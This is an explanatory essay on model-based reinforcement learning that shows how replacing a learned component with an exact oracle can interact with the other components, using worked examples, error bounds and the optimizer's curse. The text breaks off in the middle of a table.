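# Why Replacing One Part of a Learned Agent with a Perfect Version Can Break the Other Parts

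## What it means to swap a perfect part into a learned agent

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses the predictions to decide how to act. Such an agent has several components, most of them neural networks, and it is hard to tell from a poor score on a task which component caused it. Researchers therefore often replace one component with an exact version and run the agent again. Suppose a robot controller succeeds on 60% of trials with a learned model of the physics, and on 85% with the real simulator in its place. Attributing the 25-point difference to errors in the learned model is sometimes right, but it depends on assumptions about how the components work together, and those assumptions are badly wrong for some agents.

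### One decision, followed through the agent

The standard set-up, as in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017), has four ingredients. At time $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ (for a robot arm, the positions and velocities of its joints). It takes an action $a_t$, receives a number $r_t$ called the reward, and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. The agent's aim is to maximize the return, the discounted sum of all future rewards:

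$$\sum_{t'=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{t'-t}\, r(s_{t'}, a_{t'})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes near rewards count more than distant ones. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state.

Now take a robot that must push a block to a target. Its planner, the procedure that searches for good actions, first samples many action sequences at random. The dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Applying it step by step along each sequence gives a chain of predicted states, called a rollout, that shows where the robot and block would end up. Other components then score the rollouts. In the cross-entropy method (CEM), the planner keeps the best-scoring sequences, samples new ones around them, and repeats. Finally, the robot executes the first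 action of the best sequence, observes its actual state, and plans again.

Planning takes many model predictions even for small problems. The planner in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) samples 300 candidate sequences in each of 30 rounds and keeps 30 of them each time. Each sequence is five model steps long, so a single plan requires 9,000 rollouts and 45,000 predictions.

The planner can score a rollout by adding up the rewards that a reward model predicts at each step. If the task is given as an image of the desired outcome, the planner instead uses a goal cost, which measures how far the predicted end state is from the goal. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, an encoder network turns each image into a list of 192 numbers, and the goal cost is the squared distance between the list predicted for the end of the rollout and the list for the goal image.

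A rollout of $H$ steps stops long before most tasks do. Many agents therefore add a value function, a learned estimate of the total future reward from a given state onward. With a reward model and a value function, a candidate sequence gets the score

$$\hat{J} = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, \hat{r}(\hat{s}_k, a_k) + \gamma^H\, \hat{V}(\hat{s}_H)$$

where a hat marks a learned estimate. The hats on the states matter most for what follows. After the first step, the reward model $\hat{r}$ and the value function $\hat{V}$ never see a real state during planning. They see whatever the dynamics model predicts, so a change to the dynamics model changes their inputs too.

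Few agents have exactly these parts. PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018), learns only a dynamics model and uses CEM to choose actions. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plays board games and Atari, learns a policy, a value function, a reward model and a dynamics model, and uses all of them in a tree search.

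### Two uses of a dynamics model

So far, the agent has used the dynamics model to pick its next action. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) calls this decision-time planning and distinguishes it from background planning, in which the model helps train a policy. The classic example is Dyna, which *Model-based reinforcement learning* (Janner, 2020) describes as alternating between fitting the dynamics model, generating artificial experience with it, and training the policy on that experience. A related method uses the model to improve a value function's training targets.

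In decision-time planning, the agent uses the dynamics model each time it chooses an action, so replacing the model with an exact one immediately removes the effect of its errors. In background planning, those errors have already shaped the weights of the policy and value function, and their effects remain in those weights after the model is replaced.

MuZero plans both during training and at test time, and Hamrick and colleagues measured the contribution of each. They scored each variant on a scale from a random policy (0%) to full MuZero (100%). An agent that looked only one step ahead in training and did not search at test time reached a median of 46.7% across eight tasks. An agent with full search in training but none at test time reached 90.3%. Search at test time added only about ten points, which limits how much a better model at that stage is likely to help. Test-time search mattered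 a good deal more in two of the tasks, the swing-up task Acrobot and 9x9 Go.

### Removing a part and replacing it

Ablation, the older way to study a component, removes it and measures how much worse the system performs. This shows what the component contributes, faults included. An oracle substitution replaces the learned component with an exact version, called its oracle, and so measures how much the learned component's faults hurt performance. The two results can differ completely. For example, an agent may collapse without its dynamics model but gain nothing from a perfect one, because the learned model is already accurate enough.

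Researchers also test the reverse substitution, replacing a simulator with a learned model. *Embodied Tree of Thoughts* (2025) describes a robot system that plans inside a physics simulator. When a video-generating model replaced the simulator, average success fell to 21.3%, partly because the video model showed a pen going into a holder where the simulator had correctly predicted a slip. The paper calls the simulator one of the system's "indispensable and complementary components".

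An oracle substitution can leave the other components alone or let them learn again, and the choice changes what the result means.

In a frozen swap, the other components keep their existing weights. Hamrick and colleagues did this with trained MuZero agents, replacing the learned model with the environment's own simulator during search. The median gain over the baseline was about 2 percentage points. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled at the largest search budget. But the simulator held information that the screen does not show, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible, so no learned model could have achieved the full gain.

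In a retrained swap, the other components train again with the oracle in place. *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* (2022), for example, puts an oracle dynamics model in the training loop, so the value function learns from exact rollouts from the start.

A frozen swap estimates how a better dynamics model would affect an existing agent. A retrained swap estimates how good agents of that type would become if model learning were perfect. Retraining also changes the value function and the policy, so it is imprecise to call the result "the effect of the dynamics model."

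### Why the oracle is nearly always a simulator

Most of these agents run in simulators, and a simulator already computes the exact dynamics. To test a candidate sequence of actions, a researcher sets the simulator to the current state, applies the actions, records the result and rewinds. This requires the complete state, which an image of the scene doesn't provide. On a block-moving task in *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026), for example, one evaluation program restores the full recorded simulator state, including joint velocities. The true reward function is usually just as easy to obtain, because someone wrote it by hand. *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (2024) gives it to every planner so that reward errors can't affect a comparison between dynamics models.

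The main obstacle is time. The planners in *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) sample 256 candidates in each of four rounds. On a liquid-transport task, one simulator evaluation takes about 1.5 seconds, so a full search run sequentially would take more than 25 minutes per plan. The simulator-based planners therefore use only 16 candidates per round. Such cuts are reasonable, but unless the learned planner gets the same cut, the swap weakens the search as well as making the model perfect.

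Nothing comparable exists for a value function. A value is the return that follows from a state *under a particular policy*. Computing it exactly would require running that policy from the state to the end of the task, many times if chance plays a part, for each of the thousands of end states that a planner scores. It is also unclear which policy to run. The planner acts differently once it has an exact model, so the old policy's values no longer describe the agent. Finding the values of the best possible policy would require having already solved the task. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, had a perfect simulator of the rules of chess and Go. It still needed a learned network for its policy and values.

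Goal costs have a similar problem. A simulator can measure the distance from the block to the target, but that distance is a poor guide to how much work remains if a wall is in between. So researchers can test the dynamics model much more easily than the components that score its predictions, and every convenient test may miss a fault in those components.

### Reading the gain as a share of the blame

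Let $J(\hat{f}, \hat{V})$ be the agent's real score with learned dynamics $\hat{f}$ and a learned value function $\hat{V}$, and let $J(f, \hat{V})$ be its score with exact dynamics $f$ and the same value function. People usually interpret the difference, $J(f, \hat{V}) - J(\hat{f}, \hat{V})$, as the number of points lost because of errors in the dynamics model. In the opening example, the agent scored 40 points below perfect, and exact dynamics raised its score by 25. On this interpretation, the dynamics model accounts for 25 of the lost points and everything else accounts for the other 15.

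This bookkeeping assumes that effects add, meaning that repairing one component yields the same gain whether or not the others have been repaired. Testing this takes four measurements: failures with neither of two components, with each alone, and with both. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for plans written by language models, reports these as failures per plan for GPT-5.4, where one component tracks the state of the world and the other checks for hazards. These components are added to the system and neither is an oracle, but the arithmetic is the same. Each additive prediction in the column below is the starting figure minus both separate improvements.

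| Type of failure | Neither | State tracking only | Safety checks only | Additive prediction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.75 | 0.69 | 1.57 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Latent | 1.11 | 1.13 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Irreversible | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The effects of separate changes very nearly add for immediate failures, but not for latent failures, which show up only later in a plan. State tracking alone looks useless against latent failures (the figure goes from 1.11 to 1.13), but adding it to safety checks cuts the figure by more than a third, from 0.55 to 0.34. Someone who had tested it only on its own would have discarded it. The interaction is the difference between the effect of making the changes together and the sum of their separate effects.

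The bookkeeping also assumes that the remaining components behave as they did before the swap. A frozen swap keeps their weights the same but changes their inputs. Exact dynamics lead the planner to different end states, and the value function has to score them whether or not its training included anything similar. In some agents, the harm from this change exceeds the benefit of exact dynamics by so much that the swap destroys performance.

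### The 2019 "dynamics bottleneck"

A well-known example of the usual reading comes from *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2019), which ran ten model-based algorithms and four model-free ones (which learn a policy without any dynamics model) on 18 simulated control tasks. The model-based algorithms stopped improving at scores well below those of the model-free ones, and well below their own scores with ground-truth dynamics. PETS, for instance, levelled off after 400,000 time steps at a score far below the one it reached with the exact simulator. Wang and colleagues named this plateau the dynamics bottleneck.

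The inference was better founded for PETS than it would be for most agents, because PETS has no learned policy or value function for the swap to disturb, so unfamiliar inputs are hardly a concern. But the result still depends on the planner. The same benchmark found that planning further ahead often lowered the score, which Wang and colleagues attributed to too little search in a space that grows exponentially with the length of the plan. The measured gap between learned and exact dynamics therefore applies to one particular setting of a limited search.

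Other researchers adopted the label and proposed solutions. In *Planning with Exploration*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attributed the plateau to errors in the estimated reward of whole trajectories and proposed more exploration to overcome it.

The 2019 result no longer describes the field. Months later, Janner reported that MBPO, a Dyna-style method that keeps its rollouts short, matched the final scores of the best model-free algorithms, often with a tenth of the data. Then Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, returned to PETS and used an automatic search to choose its settings. On HalfCheetah, a task in which a two-legged simulated animal has to run fast, final returns rose about tenfold over those from an expert's hand-tuned settings, with the dynamics still learned. Some of this gain was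 a fluke, since the animal had discovered cartwheeling and at times went fast enough to crash the simulator. Hopper, a one-legged jumping task, gives better evidence. Returns there rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2, and tuning the planner helped more than tuning the model's training.

The exact-dynamics version of PETS might have improved just as much with the same tuning. Still, tuning can considerably raise the level at which an agent with a learned model plateaus, without giving it a perfect model. In *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, a popular account of the work, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call the model and the planner "weirdly intertwined systems". The planner's choices also determine which data the model learns from, so changing only the planner's settings still changes the model.

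Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) ran a cleaner comparison in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*. They trained the dynamics models on a fixed set of 500 episodes, so the planner did not affect the training data, and they used no value function. They also tuned the planner on the true simulator and then held its settings fixed, which if anything favours the simulator. On four of the five tasks, the learned models scored only marginally below the simulator, so they were not much of a bottleneck on those tasks.

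Every learned model failed on the fifth task, a simulated humanoid. The planner had found action sequences that the model predicted would leave the humanoid floating in mid-air. The model was certainly wrong about floating, but the error was harmful because the planner searched thousands of candidates and kept the ones that scored best, including those that scored well only because the model was wrong. If we judged by a swap, we would attribute the whole failure to the dynamics model, though the search also contributed.

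## Two reasons why component errors do not add up

Swapping components can't show how much each one contributed to a failure like the humanoid's. The reason is easier to see if we consider the score of a single plan before the search.

### The error in one plan's score

Suppose the agent is in a known state $s_0$ and the planner is scoring one sequence of $H$ actions. To keep the algebra short, assume that chance plays no part, so the sequence leads to definite states $s_1, \ldots, s_H$. The dynamics model predicts $\hat{s}_1, \ldots, \hat{s}_H$ instead, and the planner gives the sequence the score $\hat{J}$ from Section 1: the predicted rewards plus the learned value of $\hat{s}_H$, all discounted. The sequence's true worth is

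$$G = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, r(s_k, a_k) + \gamma^H\, V(s_H)$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $V(s_H)$ is the return that the best possible policy would collect from $s_H$ onward. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, judge value functions against the same standard. It is convenient because it stays the same when someone alters the agent.

Adding and subtracting the true reward and true value of the *predicted* states splits the error into three parts:

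$$\begin{aligned}
\hat{J} - G ={}& \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k \left[\hat{r}(\hat{s}_k, a_k) - r(\hat{s}_k, a_k)\right] && \text{(reward error)} \\
&+ \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k \left[r(\hat{s}_k, a_k) - r(s_k, a_k)\right] + \gamma^H \left[V(\hat{s}_H) - V(s_H)\right] && \text{(wrong-state effect)} \\
&+ \gamma^H \left[\hat{V}(\hat{s}_H) - V(\hat{s}_H)\right] && \text{(value error)}
\end{aligned}$$

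The reward error is the reward model's error on the states it receives, and the value error is the value function's error on the end state it receives. The wrong-state effect is the error caused by the rollout reaching the wrong states, which would remain even if the reward and value functions were exact.

The three parts add up exactly, but that doesn't mean exact dynamics would remove the wrong-state effect and leave the other two parts unchanged.

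### The swap changes the value error

With exact dynamics, every $\hat{s}_k$ in the formula becomes $s_k$, and the wrong-state effect vanishes. But the value error changes from $\hat{V}(\hat{s}_H) - V(\hat{s}_H)$ to $\hat{V}(s_H) - V(s_H)$, because the value function is now evaluated at a different state. The reward error changes in the same way, and this effect is called substitution-induced shift.

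Suppose a plan ends in a state worth 10, ignoring discounting and the rewards along the way. The dynamics model instead predicts an end state worth 7, which the value function rates at 8. The score is 2 too low because the dynamics error lowers it by 3 and the value function's error raises it by 1. If the value function's error stayed at 1, exact dynamics would leave the score 1 too high. But if the value function rates the true end state at 16, exact dynamics leave the score 6 too high, which triples the size of the error.

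The same error can also be split by taking the value error at the true end state, $16 - 10 = +6$, and measuring the wrong-state effect with the learned value function, $8 - 16 = -8$. These also sum to $-2$. The dynamics model's contribution is therefore $-3$ points when measured with the exact value function and $-8$ when measured with the learned one. A frozen swap removes the $-8$. Neither figure is the only correct measure of the error due to the dynamics model, and the 5-point difference between them equals the difference between the learned value function's errors at the two end states.

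How much those errors differ in real agents depends on which states the value function was trained on. *Dyna*-style agents train on experience simulated by a model, which can include states that no sequence of actions could reach. Real experience never corrects the values of these states, and *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (2020) describes those values as "essentially arbitrary". Exact dynamics may then help both by giving the correct end state and by having the value function evaluate a state it has learned about.

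The opposite can happen when the dynamics model learns to suit the value function. *VPFlow* (2026) trains its dynamics model to predict internal states from which the value function computes the correct value. Those states need not match the encodings of the real images that follow. In a maze task with image input, the agent's 16-step rollouts strayed further from the real encodings than a comparison agent's did, yet their value error was lower and the agent reached the goal. That low error is a result of using the dynamics model and value function together, so it is little evidence of how accurate the value function would be on exact future encodings.

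Value errors can also persist because the agent never visits the states where they occur. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example with two possible end states, where the value function overrates the worse one. From one starting point, the planner always reaches the better end state, so it never corrects the error. From another, it goes to the worse end state because of the same error. Replacing a component could expose such an error by changing which states the planner reaches.

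The true reward is undefined for some predicted states. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) gives an example from a simplified video game in which a ship shoots at targets. A flawed dynamics model produces a garbled picture of an explosion that the real game could never show. A reward function could give that picture any score and still be perfectly accurate in the game. For such states, it is safer to use the split that measures errors at the true states.

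### The agent acts on a comparison

Now suppose there is no shift, so the value function makes the same error about a plan whether the end state comes from the learned dynamics or the exact ones. The errors in each plan's score then add exactly. Their effects on the agent's return still may not add, because the agent receives the true return of whichever plan scored highest, rather than the score itself.

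Suppose plan P has a true return of 10 and plan Q has a true return of 8. The dynamics model and the value function introduce no error into the estimate for P. For Q, the dynamics model's errors lower the estimate by 4 points, and the value function's errors raise it by 4 points.

| Exact components | Score of P | Score of Q | Plan chosen | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | P | 10 |
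| Dynamics only | 10 | 12 | Q | 8 |
| Value function only | 10 | 4 | P | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 8 | P | 10 |

The fully learned agent makes the best choice because its two errors cancel. Making only the dynamics exact removes the error that lowered Q and leaves the value function's overestimate uncorrected, so the agent loses 2 points.

A researcher seldom has an exact value function, so in practice only the first two rows would be available. From those rows alone, the learned dynamics model would look better than the true dynamics. The remaining rows show that the model's error helped only because it offset the error in the learned value function.

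### Measuring the interaction

Section 1 wrote $J(\hat{f}, \hat{V})$ for the agent's real score with learned dynamics and a learned value function, with the hats coming off as exact versions go in. In that notation, the two-way interaction is

$$I = \left[J(f,V) - J(\hat{f},\hat{V})\right] - \left[J(f,\hat{V}) - J(\hat{f},\hat{V})\right] - \left[J(\hat{f},V) - J(\hat{f},\hat{V})\right]$$

This simplifies to

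$$I = J(f,V) - J(f,\hat{V}) - J(\hat{f},V) + J(\hat{f},\hat{V})$$

For plans P and Q, $I = 10 - 8 - 10 + 10 = 2$. The separate effects add up to a loss of 2 points, but making both components exact causes no change.

The formula works for any pair of changes. For the latent failures in the SIMMER table, it gives −0.23. A negative number is good here because the table counts failures.

An interaction also means that the effect of a swap depends on what a researcher has already swapped. If exact dynamics goes in first, its effect is $8 - 10 = -2$, and the exact value function then gets credit for $+2$. If the exact value function goes in first, its effect is 0, and so is the effect of exact dynamics afterwards. The difference between the two effects of exact dynamics, $0 - (-2) = 2$, is the interaction. This holds in general, since rearranging the formula gives

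$$I = \underbrace{\left[J(f,V) - J(\hat{f},V)\right]}_{\text{dynamics swapped second}} - \underbrace{\left[J(f,\hat{V}) - J(\hat{f},\hat{V})\right]}_{\text{dynamics swapped first}}$$

The effects of the two swaps add up to the same total in either order, so a step-by-step breakdown of the gains is not evidence that the steps are independent. Shapley values remove the dependence on order by averaging each swap's effect over all orders, but that average doesn't predict the effect of any single swap.

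### Cancellation, masking and joint effects

Changing only the errors in Q's score produces quite different patterns for the same two plans. The last five columns show the agent's true returns and the interaction.

| Pattern | Dynamics error | Value error | Neither exact | Exact dynamics | Exact value | Both exact | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | −4 | +4 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
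| Masking | +3 | +3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Joint effect | +1.5 | +1.5 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −2 |
| One faulty component | +3 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 0 |

In the masking case, either error is enough on its own to push Q above P. Repairing only one component therefore doesn't change the choice, and a researcher who tested the components one at a time would conclude that neither was at fault. In the joint effect, neither error could change the choice alone, but together they do, by raising Q to 11. Repairing either component recovers the full 2 points, so a researcher who added up the results of separate swaps would count 4 points of loss when only 2 were lost.

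Cancellation and masking both have an interaction of 2, although a single swap makes the agent worse under cancellation and has no effect under masking. So the interaction isn't enough to diagnose an agent without the four scores used to calculate it.

The additive reading works in the last row, where only one component has errors. It also works when the other component's error is too small to change the choice. For example, changing the value error from 0 to −0.5 leaves all four returns the same. Using the additive reading therefore requires evidence that one component's errors dominate.

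The size of an error is a poor guide to whether it matters. If a value function overrates every end state by 100 points, the ranking of equally long plans does not change and the agent loses nothing. But an error of 2.1 points on Q alone makes the agent choose badly. A swap therefore measures how often the component's errors change the winning plan, given the other errors still in the scores, and how much each change hurts the agent's performance. It does not measure how inaccurate the component is.

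Benchmark scores average over many decisions, which can hide interactions. Suppose half of 100 tasks show the masking pattern and half show the joint effect. The average return is 8 with neither component exact, 9 with exact dynamics, 9 with an exact value function and 10 with both. The interaction is $10 - 9 - 9 + 8 = 0$, so the errors look additive, and each appears to lower the return by 1 point. But they are not additive on any single task. On half the tasks, repairing only one component does not help, and on the other half, repairing the second adds nothing after the first. A researcher would need all four scores for each task to detect these interactions.

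### The theorems that do add errors

An obvious objection is that well-known results in reinforcement learning theory bound how much an agent can lose by adding up the errors of its components.

For value functions, the classic result comes from Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, who tightened an earlier one by Bertsekas. Their agent looks one step ahead with exact dynamics and rewards, and its value function is within $\epsilon$ of the truth at every state. Compared with the best possible policy, it loses at most

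$$\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The factor of 2 comes from a comparison like the one between P and Q. At worst, the value function is too low by $\epsilon$ for the best action's next state and too high by $\epsilon$ for another action's next state, and this happens at every step. If the reward estimates are also wrong by up to $\alpha$, the limit becomes $(2\gamma\epsilon + 2\alpha)/(1-\gamma)$, with one term for each component.

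The corresponding result for dynamics is the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh proved it for an exploration algorithm, in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2002. They needed to know how often an agent must visit a state before it can trust its estimates there. Their lemma guarantees that if every reward and transition probability in a model is close enough to the true one, every policy earns nearly the same return in the model as in reality. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the usual modern form, for rewards between 0 and 1:

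$$\left|V^{\pi}(s) - \hat{V}^{\pi}(s)\right| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

In this formula, $\hat{V}^{\pi}$ is the exact value of policy $\pi$ inside the learned model, not the output of a value network. The errors $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_T$ are the largest reward and transition errors at any state. The transition error at a state is the sum, over all next states, of the absolute difference between the true and predicted probabilities.

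Sikchi and colleagues cover the kind of planner in this section, with an approximate dynamics model and an approximate value function at the end of an $H$-step rollout. Its loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[D + \frac{\epsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^H \epsilon_v\right]$$

where the dynamics term is

$$D = \epsilon_m\left[\left(\gamma + 2\gamma^2 + \cdots + (H-1)\gamma^{H-1}\right) R_{\max} + H\gamma^H V_{\max}\right]$$

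Here $\epsilon_m$ is the largest dynamics error (half the sum of absolute differences in probability), $\epsilon_p$ is the shortfall of the planner's search, and $\epsilon_v$ is the largest value error. $R_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the largest possible reward and value. In the formula, a longer rollout reduces the weight on value errors but accumulates more dynamics error. Lin and colleagues adapt the theorem and read it as showing that the two kinds of error have "a decoupled influence on planning performance".

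The formula separates by component, but the agent's actual performance need not, because the formula only gives a ceiling on the loss. In the P and Q example, each component can shift a plan's score by up to 4 points, so each score can be off by up to 8, and picking the best-scoring plan can lose at most 16 points. Making the dynamics exact lowers that ceiling to 8 but raises the actual loss from 0 to 2. Both losses are within their ceilings, so the theorem holds even though the swap does harm.

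The upper bounds are often far larger than any possible loss. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, no policy can earn more than 100. For a five-step planner with $\epsilon_m = 0.01$, the dynamics term alone in Sikchi and colleagues' formula is about 198. A bound this loose cannot be used to identify which component caused a loss.

The weights in these formulas show how bad each error could get, not how much it contributes to a given agent's poor performance. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the simulation lemma multiplies dynamics error by the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, and concludes that reward error is less severe. But in a particular agent, a small reward error may change the chosen plan while a large dynamics error changes nothing.

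Even the worst case isn't truly additive. Lobel and Parr replace the simulation lemma's sum with the exact worst case:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.5 alone allows a value error of 50, and a transition error of 0.1 alone allows about 83. Together they allow about 92, well below the sum of 133. Lobel and Parr's worst-case example shows why. The real environment has a state that gives a reward of 1 forever. The learned model gives a lower reward in that state and, at each step, has some probability of moving to a state with no reward. Once the model has moved there, the reward error in the original state no longer matters. Lobel and Parr show that the familiar sum is only a linear approximation, accurate when both errors are close to zero.

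### Where the signs and the states go

Cancellation drops out of these theorems at an identifiable step in the proofs. Modhe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the simulation lemma as an exact equation. With the same rewards in both, the difference between a policy's return in a model $M$ and in another model $M'$ is

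$$J_M(\pi) - J_{M'}(\pi) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{M,\pi}}\!\left[\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim M} V^{\pi}_{M'}(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim M'} V^{\pi}_{M'}(s')\right]$$

where $d_{M,\pi}$ is the discounted distribution of states that the policy visits in $M$. The terms in brackets have signs, so an overestimate in one state can offset an underestimate in another. To get a training objective that works on single steps, Modhe and colleagues replace each signed term with its absolute value. The result is an upper limit that no longer distinguishes errors that offset each other from errors that pile up.

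Talvitie shows how much a summed bound can overstate the effect of model errors. One bound in the 2018 paper adds the reward model's error on real states to a dynamics term, which assumes the largest possible reward error whenever the dynamics model generates a wrong state. A tighter bound has no separate dynamics term and instead compares the rewards predicted during a rollout with the real rewards from the same actions. Its proof assumes a deterministic environment and rollouts whose actions don't depend on the state. Wrong states don't increase this bound if the predicted rewards are correct, so it depends on how the reward model and the dynamics model behave together. In the shooting game, an agent with a flawed dynamics model failed when it used a hand-written exact reward function, but planned about as well as an agent with perfect dynamics when its reward model was trained on the garbled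 screens the flawed model produced.

The bounds also depend on where the errors are. The term $\epsilon_v$ in Sikchi and colleagues' theorem is the largest value error at any state. Swapping in exact dynamics without retraining the other parts can't change this maximum, so in theory it can only improve the guarantee. But nobody can compute the maximum for an interesting task. Singh and Yee acknowledge that finding $\epsilon$ requires the optimal value function, which the agent was trying to learn.

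More practical bounds average errors over the states that a policy visits. Talvitie (2017), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adapts a bound from Ross and Bagnell that averages dynamics error over the states the policy reaches in the real environment. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages it over the states the policy reaches in the learned model. These bounds are more informative than those based on the maximum error because they ignore errors in states the policy never reaches. But each bound holds for a particular policy, and replacing a component of a planner changes the policy. Ross and Bagnell's *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) warns that a policy derived from a model usually visits different states from those used to fit the model.

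In a second version of their theorem, Sikchi and colleagues replace the maximum dynamics error with an average over the training data, but must then add terms for how much the planner's states and actions differ from those in that data. The value error remains a maximum over all states.

So a researcher who measures a value error of 1 point on the old agent's predicted end states cannot assume the same error for the agent with exact dynamics. Experiments are needed to find out how much it changes. Janner found that dynamics models trained on one policy's data stay fairly accurate on the states that nearby policies visit, so a change of policy need not make errors much larger. But that evidence is about dynamics models, and when the dynamics become exact, the value function is the component applied to unfamiliar states.

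## How a planner seeks out the errors of the parts it queries

The planner in the examples of Section 2 chose between two plans, but real planners choose among hundreds or thousands. The more plans a planner scores, the more likely it is to score one of them far too favourably.

### The winning score is too high on average

Suppose a planner chooses among ten plans, each with a true return of 10. The learned components score each plan with a random error, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is unbiased, but the planner picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the highest error. The highest of ten such errors averages about 1.5, so the chosen plan scores about 11.5 on average but still returns 10.

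For $n$ candidates, the winner's average error is

$$b_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\; n\,\phi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that an error falls below $z$. Any of the $n$ errors can be the largest, which gives the factor $n\,\phi(z)$, and the other $n-1$ must then all be smaller, which gives $\Phi(z)^{n-1}$. The result is 0 for one candidate, about 1.5 for 10, about 2.9 for 300 and about 3.9 for 10,000. If the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, the bias is $\sigma$ times as large. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis.

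In a real planner, the candidates' errors are correlated. Two nearly identical action sequences pass through nearly identical predicted states, so their errors are similar, and 300 candidates give fewer than 300 independent chances of a lucky error. But CEM selects repeatedly. If the best sequences in the first round scored highest because of errors, the second round samples around them and can find larger errors nearby.

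The bias alone does not make the agent perform worse. Suppose the plans' true returns also vary, with standard deviation $\tau$, independently of the errors. The winner's score then exceeds the average by $b_n\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$ on average, and a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of that lead reflects a higher true return. With $\tau=\sigma=1$, going from 10 candidates to 300 raises the winner's lead in score from about 2.2 to 4.1 and its lead in true return from about 1.1 to 2.0. The agent gets only half the predicted gain, but it still does better with the larger search.

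### How a stronger search can do worse

A larger search lowers the return when the dynamics model's errors are larger for bad plans than for good ones. Suppose a planner has one familiar plan with a return of 10, which the model predicts exactly. It also has some unfamiliar plans, each with a return of 7, which the model predicts with independent errors of standard deviation 2. An unfamiliar plan scores higher than the familiar one if its error exceeds 3, which happens about 7% of the time.

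| Unfamiliar plans scored | Chance that one of them wins | Average true return | Gain from exact dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 50% | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 300 | nearly 100% | 7.0 | 3.0 |

The dynamics model is equally inaccurate in all three rows, but the gain from substituting an oracle is fifteen times larger with 300 unfamiliar plans than with one. The gain depends on how thoroughly the planner searches as well as on how wrong the model is.

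*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured something similar in a planner that uses gradients. Besides sampling, such a planner repeatedly adjusts the actions in its candidate sequences in the direction that lowers the predicted cost. The task was AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze to reach a place shown in an image. An upper level of the planner sets subgoals, and the lowest level picks actions to reach them.

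At 720 saved states, Liu and colleagues stopped the search after 0, 10, 30 and 90 adjustments, executed the resulting actions in the simulator and measured how far the robot ended up from its subgoal. This error (a squared distance in the model's internal encoding) fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 adjustments, then was 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, and the gap between predicted and actual error, which they call optimism, rose from 8.6 to 16.7.

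Liu and colleagues explain the pattern with a short equation. Let $C(a)$ be the true cost of actions $a$ and $\delta(a)$ the optimism, so that the predicted cost is $\hat{C}(a) = C(a) - \delta(a)$. Each adjustment then moves the actions in the direction

$$-\nabla \hat{C}(a) = -\nabla C(a) + \nabla \delta(a)$$

The first term improves the plan, and the second makes the prediction more optimistic. The first term can dominate early on, when the plan is poor. Near a plan that no small change would improve, the first term is almost zero, so further adjustments mostly follow the second.

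The same model could still rank plans from other sources. At 300 states, Liu and colleagues executed eight plans from each of three sources and compared the model's ranking with the real one. The "proposals" in the table come from a network trained on recorded trajectories to predict which actions lead to a given goal.

| Source of the eight plans | Correlation of predicted and real rankings | How often the model picked the best plan | Real error of the model's pick | Average optimism |
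|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
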